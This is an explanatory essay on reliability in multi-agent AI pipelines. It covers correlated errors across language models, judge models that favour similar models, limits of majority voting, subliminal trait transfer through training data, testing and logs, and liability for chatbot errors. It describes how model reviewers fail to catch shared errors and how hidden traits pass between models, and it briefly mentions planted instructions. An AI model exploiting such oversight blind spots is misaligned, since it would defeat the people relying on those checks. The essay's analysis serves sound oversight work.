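*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched one third of the time. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had more options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

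Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a pipeline's models with more accurate ones can therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors harder for another model to catch.

Shared mistakes also affect models that review other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a measure of similarity that didn't treat two good models as alike merely because both were usually right. The measure they started from is

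(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

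Nine models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

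These models date from 2024, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But the reason for the bias still applies, because a reviewer that would give the same false answer has no basis for rejecting it.

### How much a second opinion adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent reviewers a group of similar ones is worth. If k reviewers have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the answer is

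k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the group equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent reviewers of the same quality would have been right almost always.

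Majority votes therefore did little good in Kohli's tests, or in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which polled 15 models:

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

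On the law questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

A vote may still be a reasonable choice, since someone without an answer key doesn't know which model is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges for online shopping data outperformed every one of its members, even though the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

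How much models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model it compared failed on the same 5% or so of a set of mathematics problems. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, so a system that could tell which model to trust on each question could have done much better than any single model.

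Using models from different companies seems an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the gain can be small. Suppose two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer accepts only 15%, both accept 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the error rates here are invented.

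In tests where models' verdicts were read from their internal activity, 9.8% of false claims got past both models in a same-family pair, and 8.9% got past both in a mixed pair. When the verdicts were read another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A designer should probably give a reviewer's accuracy priority over its family.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. They ask each model separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether 61 is smaller than 72. The two claims can't both be true, so if two models accept both, they share an error. But the test can't detect an error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

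Tower operators also made correlated errors, such as confusing a stretched arm with a folded one. People scored 4.0 to 5.8 on Kohli's measure, so their errors overlapped, though less than the models' did. This comparison favours people, because the majority answer among 100 people was counted as correct.

The Chappes could find the confusing shapes by experiment and remove them from the code. Nobody can find and remove every ordinary question that language models get wrong together. But once a developer corrects a fault in a model, every agent running the new version has the correction, which is much faster than retraining a thousand telegraph operators would have been.

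### Traits passed on in training

Language models can pass traits to each other that nobody would find by reading the messages. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment on subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

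According to Cloud and colleagues, a love of cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student started from the same base model, training it to reproduce those numbers also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. Unlike the Blanc brothers and their man at Tours, the two models need no agreed code.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small open models. The table shows how often the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student, and the median rise in those runs.

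| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting point, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting point and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

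Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the student with different standing instructions from those used in its training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained a whole model, though a much smaller one. It is too early to say whether the effect is specific to one training method or a general property of language models.

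All this happens in training, when a program changes the numbers inside a model. Reading a message in ordinary use doesn't change those numbers, so a list from an agent that prefers cats will not give the next agent a lasting preference for cats. The message can still influence the next agent's reply through its content, including any planted instructions.

The distinction is harder to maintain if a company trains its next model on its agents' saved output. Removing every mention of a trait from that output may not keep the trait out of the new model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass from a judge model to a student model through the scores the judge gives during training, even when the student reads none of the judge's text.

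### Reruns, logs and tests

Because the relays are software, a researcher can repeat a run and change one thing. Bu and colleagues planted the same error in the same 120 problems and varied only which agents saw the original question. An inspector on the Chappe line could not recreate a day's haze to see whether a more careful operator would have read the signal correctly. Comparing different dispatches sent on different days gives much weaker evidence about the cause of a failure.

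Reruns are not always identical. Even with the temperature set to zero, a repeat of Bu and colleagues' test gave different results on up to 4 of the 120 problems. If a new prompt fixes only three problems, the improvement may be due to chance. Larger systems vary more. Anthropic writes that its research agents may search different sources, and a different number of them, even when given identical prompts.

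A designer can also test a pipeline on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. Anthropic started with about 20 questions, which was enough because early changes sometimes raised the success rate from 30% to 80%. Detecting rare errors can require thousands of cases, which a program can run overnight. To be 95% sure that a pipeline fails less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%.

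The test cases must resemble the real work. Salle and colleagues argue that current tests are easy for agents that summarise, because the goal stays fixed and the agent can reread its work on disk. A pipeline could pass such a test and then lose an instruction that a real user gave only once, in conversation.

Logs can have the opposite problem from the Chappe records, with too much to read. A dispatch of 36 signals added 36 small pictures to a logbook. A run that produces 300,000 tokens generates roughly 225,000 words, which would take a person 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

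People therefore have to search the log or have a program do it. After users complained that its agents missed obvious information, Anthropic recorded the agents' steps, which let engineers see whether an agent had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool. The company also monitors patterns in what agents do, but to protect users' privacy it does not read individual conversations. Another language model could read the whole log, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote it. *Handoff Debt* points out that people and programs can inspect handoffs more easily in a regular format than in free prose.

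### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The Chappe service could fine or dismiss an operator, and the state could put him on trial. None of this works on an agent, which has no wages to lose and can't go to prison, so somebody else has to be held responsible if it refunds the wrong customer.

After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

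This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But California later put a similar principle into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

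Penalties on telegraph operators worked only as far as they changed what the operators did, and the fine for delay encouraged speed more than accuracy. Nobody can punish an agent, but a company can change what it does directly by rewriting its instructions, limiting the payments it can make or replacing its model. A company that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to make these changes, and it can also add checks that no single relay could.

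Blame is harder to divide when several businesses supply parts of the chain. The shop may use one company's pipeline software, which calls another company's model. If the log shows that the first agent summarised the email correctly and the second misread the refund policy, the businesses know where the error began. They may still disagree about whether the fault lay in the model or in the shop's instructions. Their contracts can settle how they divide the cost, but the customer didn't sign them and can still bring a claim against the shop.
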